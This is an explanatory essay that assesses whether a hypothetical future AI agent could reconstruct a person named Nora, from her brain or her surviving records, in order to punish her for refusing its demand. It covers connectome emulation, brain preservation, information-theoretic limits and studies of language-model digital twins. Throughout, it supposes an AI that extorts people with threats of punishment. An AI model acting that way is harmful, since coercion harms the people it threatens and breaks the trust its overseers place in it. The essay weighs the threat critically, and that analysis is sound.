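In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Checking the map by hand took 33 person-years. In 2025 another team released a map of a male's whole central nervous system, which has about 166,000 neurons and includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord.

The best evidence so far that wiring can reveal function comes from a model based on the FlyWire map. Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, and his colleagues built the model so that each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. They estimated from earlier work whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. They fitted only one number, the strength of a single synapse, which they assumed to be the same everywhere. They chose it so that strong activity in sugar-tasting neurons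 would drive a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. The model then predicted which other neurons would respond to tastes or to a touch on the antennae, and what would happen if researchers silenced or activated particular neurons. Its predictions agreed with experiments in 91 per cent of 164 cases.

That is an impressive result for such a crude model, but the tests covered feeding and grooming, which biologists already understood fairly well. Unlike real neurons, the model's neurons don't fire until stimulated. The model also omits gap junctions and most of the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond.

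The model's success also provides little evidence about individuals. Shiu and colleagues checked it against living flies, and the mapped fly was long dead, so they were testing what flies have in common. Even genetically identical flies have lasting quirks, such as a tendency to turn left, and a model could pass all 164 tests without sharing any quirk of the mapped fly. The agent needs Nora's quirks and memories, since it could study shared behavior such as feeding in anybody.

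### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In early March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks around a sandpit, looks for pieces of banana and stops to groom itself. Beside the fly, dots in the shape of a fly's brain light up above the caption "simultaneous brain emulation". Al Bawaba's *'Humans are next'* (2026) reported that the company had uploaded a fly's brain by putting the brain's 140,000-neuron connectome in a virtual body.

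Neuroscientists soon questioned how the brain model could control the body when it seemed to have no nerve cord, according to the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. In a real fly, circuits in the nerve cord help turn commands from the brain into steps. If the model lacks them, some other program has to produce the steps, and a viewer can't tell how much of the lifelike walking is due to the copied brain. The criticism grew sharper after Eon explained that it had combined existing models of the fly's brain and body.

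Two weeks after the announcement, another group used a deliberately absurd model to make a similar point. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that they made a network based on a roundworm's connectome control the body of a virtual fly. A reviewer of the resulting paper, *The digital sphinx*, explains that the network learned to do this by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. If a worm's wiring can be trained to make a fly's body walk, realistic walking is not evidence that a model works like a fly's brain. This doesn't prove that the connectome contributed nothing in Eon's case. A better test would be to replace the connectome with a scrambled one and see which behaviours got worse.

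Some people who want emulation to succeed also rejected the claim. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, said he had told the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence. In *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*, the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation, asked the field to agree on definitions and criteria for success. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, stood by the claim but conceded that the model isn't a perfect replica of a fly. The critics have the better case, because an emulation has to reproduce the causes of behaviour, and a video of a fly walking and grooming shows only the behaviour.

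### Mouse and human cortex

In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and by January 2025 people had corrected just over 1,700 of the long fibres that carry neurons' signals. The consortium had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse over six days. Researchers very rarely have both kinds of data from the same animal, so the cube is useful for studying how structure relates to function.

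However, the most successful predictions for this part of the brain have come from recorded neural activity rather than wiring. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching films. The network could predict how individual neurons would respond to new films, and after some retraining it worked for new mice too. An agent with a preserved brain can't use this method, because the recordings must come from neurons that still respond.

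In an earlier model of a piece of rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons, the Blue Brain Project guessed at the connections, placing them where the branches of neurons came close together. The model's activity resembled real recordings in several ways. But very different settings for neurons and synapses can produce similar activity, so the resemblance doesn't show that the modellers found the right ones. A model of Nora could likewise behave plausibly with many of her settings wrong.

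The largest comparable piece of human brain is a cubic millimetre that doctors removed during epilepsy surgery. It contains about 16,000 identified neurons, of which people had fully checked 104 by the time of the 2025 report. The table uses figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Species | Neurons | Largest map, as a share of the brain | Size of the images for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
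| Roundworm | About 300 | All | 4–12 terabytes (whole body) |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | All | 80 terabytes |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 0.2% | 1 million terabytes |
| Human | About 86 billion | 0.00007% | 2–2.8 billion terabytes |

Mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm project and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish's. Even so, Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says scientists believe human emulation will eventually happen, though it is probably a few decades away. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay connected with the 2025 report, suggests that the first emulations of flies or fish larvae could arrive within years, but that emulating mice and humans would need enormous investment.

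The agent has until 2100 and may be much better at engineering than we are, so cost and storage need not stop it. But a better microscope can't recover a detail that is no longer in the tissue. The agent's success therefore depends on which details make up a person's mind and whether preservation keeps them.

### Which details a mind depends on

Many neuroscientists think that long-term memories consist mainly of which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) asked people who work on preserving bodies and brains in the hope of later revival whether they agreed. Of the 21 who chose a standard answer, 17 agreed, 6 of them strongly, and one disagreed. Another respondent wrote instead that the view is right but that researchers shouldn't ignore molecular details.

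If this view is correct, an electron microscope can capture much of what matters. It shows the connections directly and gives some indication of their strength. Researchers who remapped the worm, for example, estimated the strength of each synapse from the number of slices it spanned. Shiu's fly model did well with even less information, using only the number and type of synapses and giving each one the same strength.

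The worm experiments are evidence that connections aren't enough. The images also contain little information about the receptors at a synapse or the channels that make a neuron more or less excitable. Differences in these molecules may make two synapses that look the same act differently. If a person's memories depend on such differences, the agent has to measure molecules too. Researchers have begun to do this by labelling the proteins in tissue and swelling it so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve it. One team has located more than 20 proteins in a single specimen of mouse brain, but nobody has done this for a whole mammalian brain.

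A mind might also depend on activity that stops at death, but long-term memory probably doesn't. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients can wake with their memories intact. A person's last few thoughts may well be lost, but the agent needs the memories of her life that Nora had in 2040.

Some losses may do little harm. In an experiment that McKenzie and colleagues describe, researchers cut off whole branches of neurons in the visual cortex, destroying thousands of synapses, and the neurons still responded to lines at the same angles. It is hard to know whether a memory would be as robust, because it may be stored in fewer places than the response to a line.

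Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can settle which details are necessary. The candidates they list include glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones and the rules by which synapses change. Researchers could build a very detailed model of a small animal, such as a worm, and remove one kind of detail at a time to see what stops working. This would show which details the worm needs to find food, but somebody would have to read a known memory out of preserved tissue to show which details a person's memory needs. Several of the practitioners wanted such evidence before they would trust a wiring diagram as a sign that memories had survived.

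### What preservation keeps

The best-tested method is aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation. Technicians pump an aldehyde through the blood vessels, which links the brain's molecules and fixes them in place. They then add antifreeze and cool the brain for storage. The Brain Preservation Foundation offered prizes for preserving an entire brain well enough to trace its neurons in samples from every region. This method won the prize for small mammals in 2016 with a rabbit's brain and the prize for large mammals in 2018 with a pig's.

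So the method can keep the connections in a large animal's brain. It also keeps many proteins in place, but the links it creates between molecules rule out biological revival with any existing technology. This matters to someone who thinks she can survive only as the same living brain. Cryopreservation without aldehydes might avoid the problem, but the antifreeze shrinks the brain so much that researchers have struggled to tell whether the connections are intact.

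McKenzie and colleagues note that nobody has shown preservation of this quality across a whole human brain. Technicians can start preserving a laboratory animal's brain before its blood stops flowing, but with a person they have to wait until a doctor declares death. Meanwhile, the brain begins to break down, and blocked blood vessels can keep the chemicals out. For a brain cooled within minutes of death, the practitioners estimated how long it would take to reach a 50 per cent chance that even perfect technology could no longer trace 95 per cent of the synapses. Most gave a figure between three hours and five days.

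### What the practitioners expect

McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 people, and 22 responded between April and June 2025. About three-quarters did research, and 13 had worked in the field for at least ten years.

The practitioners thought emulation had a better chance than other methods of reviving people preserved by 2025. On average, they gave a 62 per cent chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive any of them, compared with 53 per cent for rebuilding the body molecule by molecule and 23 per cent for repairing its cells with tiny machines. These figures assume that the preserved people are still in storage and that technology has advanced as far as it practically can.

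The practitioners were less confident about individual cases. Each imagined a particular person, usually themselves, dying within a month, and estimated how likely each of several problems was to ruin the chance of revival if everything else went well.

| Problem | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| The method is inadequate even under ideal conditions | 38% |
| The person dies too far from a provider | 36% |
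| The staff carry out the procedure badly | 35% |
| Nobody discovers the death soon enough | 34% |
| The organisation storing the brain fails | 33% |
| Humanity dies out first | 32% |

The problems are related, so multiplying these figures would not give a person's overall chance.

The survey's numbers are best read as the opinions of people committed to the field. More than half of those invited didn't answer, and those who did are likely to be optimistic about a field they chose to enter. McKenzie and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that preserve people or plan to, acknowledge both the likely optimism and the financial interests.

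Sixteen of the 22 practitioners at least leaned towards calling emulation of a person revival with continuity of experience, 5 leaned the other way and one was unsure. In an earlier survey of people interested in cryonics, only about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, 35 per cent regarded teletransportation as survival and 40 per cent as death. People who work on preservation are unusually willing to identify with a copy, perhaps because those who aren't have less reason to enter the field. McKenzie and colleagues add that people with this view may have more to fear if whoever controls the system running their emulation doesn't have their interests at heart.

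### Nora's brain and other people's

For a Nora who expects a company to preserve her brain, the threat depends on one more probability. Let *v* be the chance that her own brain will still contain enough for the agent to make an accurate emulation. With the earlier figures for the agent (1 per cent), for the emulation being her (40 per cent) and for the punishment ($1 million), her expected loss from refusing is

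0.01 × 0.4 × *v* × $1,000,000 = $4,000 × *v*,

so she has reason to pay $1,000 only if *v* is above 25 per cent. The survey doesn't settle whether it is. The figure of 62 per cent is about reviving anyone at all, and a single preserved brain has to escape every problem in the table.

In the original story, Nora's family cremates her, which destroys every synapse, so no scanner can recover her brain's wiring. If she expects this in 2030, she can ignore any threat that depends on scanning her brain, however advanced the agent may be. Of all the people who have died, the agent could use this method on at most the few whose brains somebody preserved in time and stored intact, without interruption, until it arrived. To rebuild Nora, it would have to work from what she wrote and what others remembered of her.

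## Inferring a mind from surviving records

In November 2015, LessWrong users gjm and jacob_cannell argued about whether the traces a dead person left outside the brain could ever be enough to bring that person back. They were commenting on *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin*, a post about building simulations with a pleasant afterlife, and one of their examples was Cannell's grandfather.

### How many bits make a person?

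gjm's argument measures information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

1. Specifying a person accurately enough takes *X* bits.
2. Our successors will have *Y* usable bits about that person.
3. *Y* is far smaller than *X*.
4. Therefore, our successors can't reconstruct that person.

On this view, an AI could at best make somebody who somewhat resembled the grandfather.

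Cannell thought *X* was smaller than gjm supposed. An adult brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and he said a typical one stores only a bit or two. Because synapses are highly redundant, he thought compression might reduce the total to as little as 10¹⁰ bits. Much of that would be the same in every human mind, so specifying how one person differs from the rest would take even less.

He also disputed what "accurately enough" means. He thinks identity comes in degrees, so a reconstruction only has to get close. He also thinks people remember so little of what they said a few years ago that even 10¹⁰ bits is generous. He cares most that the grandfather's memories agree with other people's memories and with recorded history. Several versions of the grandfather might exist, just as one man can have several biographies, and some would be more authentic than others.

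gjm agreed that identity comes in degrees but didn't think this solved the problem. If somebody simulated a great-great-great-great-great-aunt Olga, about whom gjm knew nothing, gjm would have no way to tell how closely the simulation resembled her. It would therefore be worth little more to gjm than a simulation of a random stranger. Cannell asked what gjm would say on waking in a simulated heaven in 2046 with all the same memories. gjm replied that nobody in that position could know that the memories were the same. Cannell answered that, for all he knows, his own past is a fantasy too. gjm thought this confused what is possible with what is likely.

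Consistency with history is a weak test when little history survives. Any mind that would have written Nora's messages passes it, whether it loves her sister or resents her. But Cannell is right that *X* depends on how much error is acceptable. The surviving information limits how closely a reconstruction could resemble Nora, and whether a rough likeness would be her depends on the theory of identity.

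### A budget for Nora

Suppose a million words of Nora's writing survive, enough to fill about ten novels. Words are partly predictable from the words around them, so each carries perhaps 10 bits of information. Her writing then contains about 10⁷ bits.

Published estimates of what a mind holds are much larger. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that a person accumulates about 10⁹ bits of memory in a lifetime, based on experiments on how much people retain of what they read and see. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues measured synapses in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, and concluded that each could store about 4.7 bits. If that figure held for all 10¹⁴ synapses in a human brain, they could store 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits.

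| Estimate | Bits | Nora's writing as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer, memories of a lifetime | 10⁹ | 1% |
| Cannell, lower figure | 10¹⁰ | 0.1% |
| Cannell, upper figure | 10¹⁴ | 0.00001% |
| 10¹⁴ synapses at Bartol's 4.7 bits | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.000002% |

Landauer estimated how much people can show they have learned. The synaptic figures measure storage, much of which may hold nothing specific to Nora. Landauer's figure is therefore the fairer comparison if the agent wants her memories, but even by that measure, her writing contains at most a hundredth of the information.

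Recordings do less to close the gap than their size suggests. An hour of ordinary video can take up more than 10¹⁰ bits, Cannell's lower figure for a whole mind, but nearly all of them record the wallpaper, the light and the movement of Nora's sleeves. If she talks throughout, the hour contains about 9,000 words, or roughly 10⁵ bits, and her tone and expressions add some more. This is why gjm counted only usable bits. Her writing also contains fewer usable bits than its length suggests, because many of her messages are routine, such as telling somebody that her train is late.

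Cannell also thought DNA would help, and noted that burial can preserve it for thousands of years. Cremation destroys it, but a hospital might still have a sample of Nora's blood. People differ at several million places in the genome, so Nora's genome might add tens of millions of bits, more than all her writing. Most of these differences probably have little effect on the mind, though. None of them records an event in her life, so identical twins remember different things even though their DNA is nearly the same.

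### What knowledge of other people adds

The agent can assume that Nora fears falling and recognises faces without learning it from her messages, because nearly all humans do. If she mentions growing up in Leeds, the agent can infer the weather, the accent and probably much of what she learned at school. This general knowledge lowers *X*, which only has to cover how Nora differs from what the agent would expect.

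The LessWrong post *AI Reading Group Thoughts (2/?)* reports an informal discussion in which one participant, Scott, expected that a superintelligence could rebuild a person well enough from their blog and other people's reports. He thought that people consist largely of coarse traits such as introversion, and that the AI might infer hidden thought processes from everything else it knew. Similarly, an alien engineer rebuilding a car from videos might give it a combustion engine, even though no video showed one.

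According to the post, whether a mind could be inferred from surviving records depends on facts about human minds that nobody yet knows. Human variation might come from a limited number of starting values, perhaps four hundred thousand, each with a small range. Features that seem unrelated might also constrain each other. The post's example is an old Pokémon game in which a creature's speed helps reveal whether it is one of the rare shiny ones.

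If each of the 400,000 values had eight possible settings, each would take 3 bits to specify, and all of them would take 1.2 million bits. Nora's writing contains about eight times as much information. So on this hypothesis, the agent might have enough to recover her character if at least an eighth of the information in her writing bears on those values. It would still lack most of her memories, because these depend on what happened to her as well as what she was like.

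The writer also considers the opposite possibility, that people have many parts that vary independently. In that case, we could infer little about the rest of a person from a few noisy facts. We would lose the dreams she never described, the opinions she never had reason to mention, and the conversations that mattered only to her and a friend who is also dead. A commenter gave a more ordinary example, the faces of people he had seen at the gym the day before. The writer didn't expect an AI to recover that memory but would accept waking up without it.

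Scott's view is more plausible for traits than for memories. Someone who knows that Nora is introverted can guess that she left parties early, but not what she and her sister quarrelled about.

### Why more intelligence can't replace a missing trace

Two possible Noras could have written the same messages and made the same impression on everyone, even if one dreamed about the sea the night before refusing and the other dreamed about a train. Neither mentioned the dream or did anything differently because of it. The agent would have identical records in both cases, so however intelligent it was, it could only guess which dream she had.

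Information theory states the general limit. Let *M* be Nora's mind, *R* her records and *G* the reconstruction that the agent derives from them. Let *I*(*M*; *R*) be the number of bits that the records provide about her mind, beyond what the agent knows about people in general. If the agent has no other access to her, then

*I*(*M*; *G*) ≤ *I*(*M*; *R*).

This result, the data-processing inequality, means that nothing the agent does to the records can make the reconstruction more informative about Nora than the records themselves. If her distinctive memories take 10⁹ bits to specify and the records contain 10⁷, at least 990 million bits remain unknown even after the agent has read everything perfectly. If the unknown bits are like independent coin tosses, the agent's chance of guessing them all correctly is at most one in 2 to the power of 990 million.

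A cleverer agent can get closer to the limit. It might notice that Nora's sentences become shorter whenever she mentions her sister, which a human biographer could miss. A dream that seemed to leave no trace might have influenced her choice of a word, so people should be careful about declaring a particular fact unrecoverable. Finding that dream wouldn't break the limit, though, because the word would be a trace of it.

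The limit also allows a good likeness to be made from little information, if it only has to be broad. Describing someone on 100 traits with eight levels each takes 300 bits, and a few pages of writing might supply many of them. gjm's argument is strong against a reconstruction with Nora's memories but much weaker against one with only her manner and opinions.

### How well language models predict individuals

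Researchers now test how much a computer can infer about a person by giving a language model information about them and asking it to answer questions as that person would. They often call the resulting behavioural model a digital twin.

The best-known test is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and views for about two hours each, producing transcripts of roughly 6,500 words. A language model then used each transcript to predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants also took the survey and repeated it two weeks later.

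The study became famous for a result of 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the model predicted people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own, not that it got 85 per cent of the answers right. A model that knew only their demographic details reached about 70 per cent on the same scale. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives 83 per cent for interviews and 74 per cent for demographic details in the same study, so the interviews' advantage depends on the version of the results.

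Park and colleagues have since revised the study using Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in September 2026. They now report the share of answers that match exactly.

| Source of the answers | Matches with the person's answers |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic details | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
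| Smaller model, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on someone's age, sex, politics and similar details were hardly more accurate than always choosing the most popular answer. Using the interview and survey answers together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of those predictions and the person's own consistency. The model sometimes found the answer in the transcript and sometimes inferred it, for example by assuming that a full-time student has no supervisor at work.

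Nora's decision whether to pay is more like the choices in another part of the study, where people played economic games for real money. The personal information didn't help the model predict those choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by an average of 0.29 when it had the interview and survey answers, and by 0.27 when it had only demographic details. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. People's own later choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21.

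The models also exaggerated how strongly people respond to changes in their situation. Across five experiments, the version with interviews and surveys overestimated effect sizes by a median factor of 4.9. An agent that used such a model to judge whether threats work could lose money. In the example with 1,000 people, punishing refusal loses money if it raises payment by 2 percentage points, but a model with a similar bias might predict a rise of nearly 10 points.

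### Tests on new questions

Another project, Twin-2K-500, collected answers to 500 questions from each of 2,058 people. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) reports that the researchers held back 88 questions as a test. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the twins were 71.7 per cent accurate on average, about 87.7 per cent of the accuracy people achieved when they answered again. But this first test didn't compare the twins with models that had only demographic details.

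Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring by algorithm and sharing misinformation, and compared each person's responses with the twin's on 164 outcomes. Their accuracy measure gives credit for near misses, so if a person chooses 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin chooses 6, the twin scores 0.833. They also measured correlation, which shows how well the twins capture differences between people.

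| Information the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Fourteen demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None; random answers without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The hundreds of extra answers brought almost no gain in accuracy over demographic details. They did help the twins rank people, though the correlation was weak, at 0.2. The twins' answers were also closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own, and they varied less than real people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins also tended to answer factual questions perfectly when their human counterparts did not. A model of Nora with this fault might detect a flaw in the threat that she would have missed.

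Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement. Park and colleagues' revised results are more encouraging. The version of Claude given the most information about a person agreed with that person 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 per cent of the time, so it was no longer mostly imitating an average human. The tests may partly explain the difference. Park and colleagues asked about familiar attitudes and gave their model the person's answers to other questions in the same survey, whereas Peng and colleagues often used situations the original questions hadn't covered. Nora's messages may contain many opinions about politics and work, but hardly anything about threats from machines that don't exist yet.

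The agent's records are also older than the choices it wants to predict. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave models the background details and pre-2023 survey answers of people in a Dutch panel, then tested how well the models predicted the same people's later answers. The earlier answers helped the models match the overall pattern of responses, especially on stable attributes and values, but predictions for individuals remained limited. An agent with similar tools would be better at estimating how a population would respond to a threat than at predicting how Nora would.

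None of these studies used records that people happened to leave behind. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Nora's case. In that study, models read people's Facebook posts and took a 60-question personality test as if they were those people. The models weren't consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and longer writing samples didn't reliably reduce the error. The models did best on people with average personalities, for whom a guess near the middle is usually close.

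Di Cursi and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three open models, all well behind the best systems of late 2026, so a newer model might learn more from the same posts. But their result shows that a lot of text can contain little a model can use, so two hours of questions about someone's life may reveal more than years of everyday messages.

### What survey answers leave out

Park and colleagues used a survey with 150 core questions. If each had three equally likely answers, a complete set would contain about 240 bits. A perfect score would show that the model had recovered 240 bits about a person, a tiny part of the 10⁹ bits that Landauer attributed to memory. The actual figure is lower because most people's answers are partly predictable from their other answers.

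This may explain why the models' accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent when Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 per cent of each transcript. A short conversation can reveal much about someone's general outlook, and the rest of the transcript contains memories that the survey doesn't cover.

A correct answer also doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Suppose Nora says she distrusts banks because one took her father's house. A model might predict the distrust from her age and politics without any record of the house. It would get the survey question right but couldn't reproduce what her sister remembers Nora saying about their father. *Identity from the Outside* notes that Park and colleagues didn't test whether their agents could pass for the person in conversation, convince someone who knew the person well, or remain convincing over time. Even a model that passed all these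 tests might not feel anything.

Companies already sell chatbots that imitate the dead, using their messages, posts, photographs and recordings. In 2016, Eugenia Kuyda made one from the text messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died in an accident. Spitale and Germani (2025) note in *The Making of Digital Ghosts* that such a program inevitably says things the dead person never said, so even the best is an approximation. Some services play back or retrieve the person's own words. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) observe in *Beloved Afterlives* that others can produce fluent speech with no visible source in the records. A grieving friend may find this speech comforting or lifelike even if the program has invented the thoughts it expresses.

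### Computing the past from physics

Some people who hope to resurrect the dead think physical processes never destroy information, so the agent could rebuild a mind without letters or recordings. If so, RationalWiki's objection that the data no longer exist is wrong in principle.

1. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different pasts can't lead to exactly the same present.
2. The complete state of the world in 2100 therefore determines the state of Nora's brain in 2030.
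3. A sufficiently powerful agent could measure the state of the world in 2100.
4. It could then compute backwards and recover her brain.

The first premise is widely accepted for isolated systems, although on some interpretations of quantum mechanics measurement involves a random, irreversible change. The premise doesn't conflict with the second law of thermodynamics, which says that entropy tends to increase. When someone burns a letter, the smoke, ash, heat and light together still depend on what the letter said, although no one can read it from them.

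The argument fails at its third premise. Cremation turns most of Nora's brain into gas, which spreads through the atmosphere within a few years. Plants absorb some of the carbon, and animals eat the plants. To trace the atoms back, the agent has to measure everything they have collided with, and everything those things have collided with, which soon includes much of the planet. The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms. A memory that used one atom to describe each of them would be as large as the Earth, and the agent would also have to account for the disturbance from building and using that memory.

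Even the whole Earth would not be enough, because some of the information has left as light. A human body gives off more than 10²² photons of infrared light every second. Walls and air absorb most of them, but the warmth eventually escapes into space as more infrared light. Light that left the Earth in 2030 is 70 light years away by 2100, and the agent can't catch up with it because nothing travels faster. Detectors already far out in space could intercept some of it, but nobody has placed any there by 2030.

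Chaos makes the remaining measurements nearly useless for computing backwards. When two molecules collide, a tiny error in their positions becomes a larger error in the directions they take. If each collision multiplies the error by 100, an error of one part in 10³⁰ grows as large as the quantity itself after 15 collisions. A molecule of air collides with others several billion times a second, so the agent's calculation, which has to go back 70 years, goes wrong within a few billionths of a second.

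Quantum mechanics also prevents the agent from measuring an unknown state perfectly. Suppose the agent measures whether an atom's spin points up or down, and the result is up. The spin might already have pointed up, or it might have pointed sideways and had an even chance of either result. The measurement can't distinguish these cases, and it leaves the spin pointing up in both, so measuring again doesn't help.

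Physicists have rewound single photons to earlier states without first measuring those states, but they had the photons under control in a laboratory. To rewind Nora's brain this way, the agent would need the same control over everything that the brain's atoms had interacted with, including the light that escaped. The effort can also grow exponentially with the number of particles. A quantum computer might handle chaos better, since small errors in the state of a whole quantum system don't grow in the same way, but the agent would still have to get the correct state into the computer.

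A defender may be right that anything in Nora's brain that mattered to who she was must have affected something else, and so can't have vanished, but those effects aren't necessarily usable traces. Nora's dream about the sea changed the warmth of her brain very slightly, which changed the motion of the air in her bedroom. By morning the difference was spread over so many molecules that no measurement of a few of them could have revealed the dream.

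The agent could instead simulate many possible pasts forwards and keep those that lead to the surviving evidence. Cannell described a similar idea, in which AI historians would keep a simulation of the past consistent with what people know. Simulating forwards avoids having to reverse every collision, and it is a sensible way to use letters, photographs and physical remains. But the agent would keep every past that fits the evidence, including the one where Nora dreamed about a train.

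### Would erasing her records protect Nora?

Nora could try to erase her records, as some frightened LessWrong users hoped to do with theirs, but how much this helped her would depend on how the agent used the records.

If the agent punishes people only when it has written proof of refusal, deleting her message to her friend could help. Suppose this lowers the chance that proof survives from 30 to 10 per cent. With the earlier figures of 1 per cent for the agent and $1 million for the punishment, a Nora who expected to be alive in 2100 would reduce her expected loss by

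0.01 × 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $2,000.

If she expected to be dead and cared about a reconstruction only 4 per cent as much as she did about herself, the benefit would be $80. That might justify spending an evening deleting messages. Deleting them would also weaken the threat, because someone who can easily reduce the danger has less reason to comply.

If the agent punishes everyone without a receipt, deleting her records doesn't help her. It could make things worse if the agent took a gap in them as a sign that she knew of the threat. She might also delete the posts that show she is a firm refuser, and those posts would protect her from an agent that leaves such people alone.

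Whether Nora can prevent a reconstruction by deleting some of her writing depends on how much the agent needs. If recovering her takes 10⁹ bits, her 10⁷ bits of writing were never enough, and deleting nine-tenths of them only makes the failed reconstruction less accurate. If 1.2 million bits are enough, the same deletion leaves one million, which might narrowly prevent the reconstruction. If the agent needs only her general outlook, partial deletion does very little, as Park and colleagues found when they discarded most of each interview.

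She also can't delete everything. Her friend has a copy of the refusal, companies keep backups, and her sister remembers her. If someone has already uploaded her messages to a service that imitates people, it may be hard to find out how to remove them. Shi and DiFranzo found little public information about deletion or export for 77 of the 93 memorial services and related systems they examined, although some may offer controls they don't describe publicly. The law may not help her family after her death either, since the European Union's data protection regulation doesn't cover the dead, as Spitale and Germani note. Nora would have to do most of the deleting while she was alive, and her family would lose letters and photographs they might want to keep.
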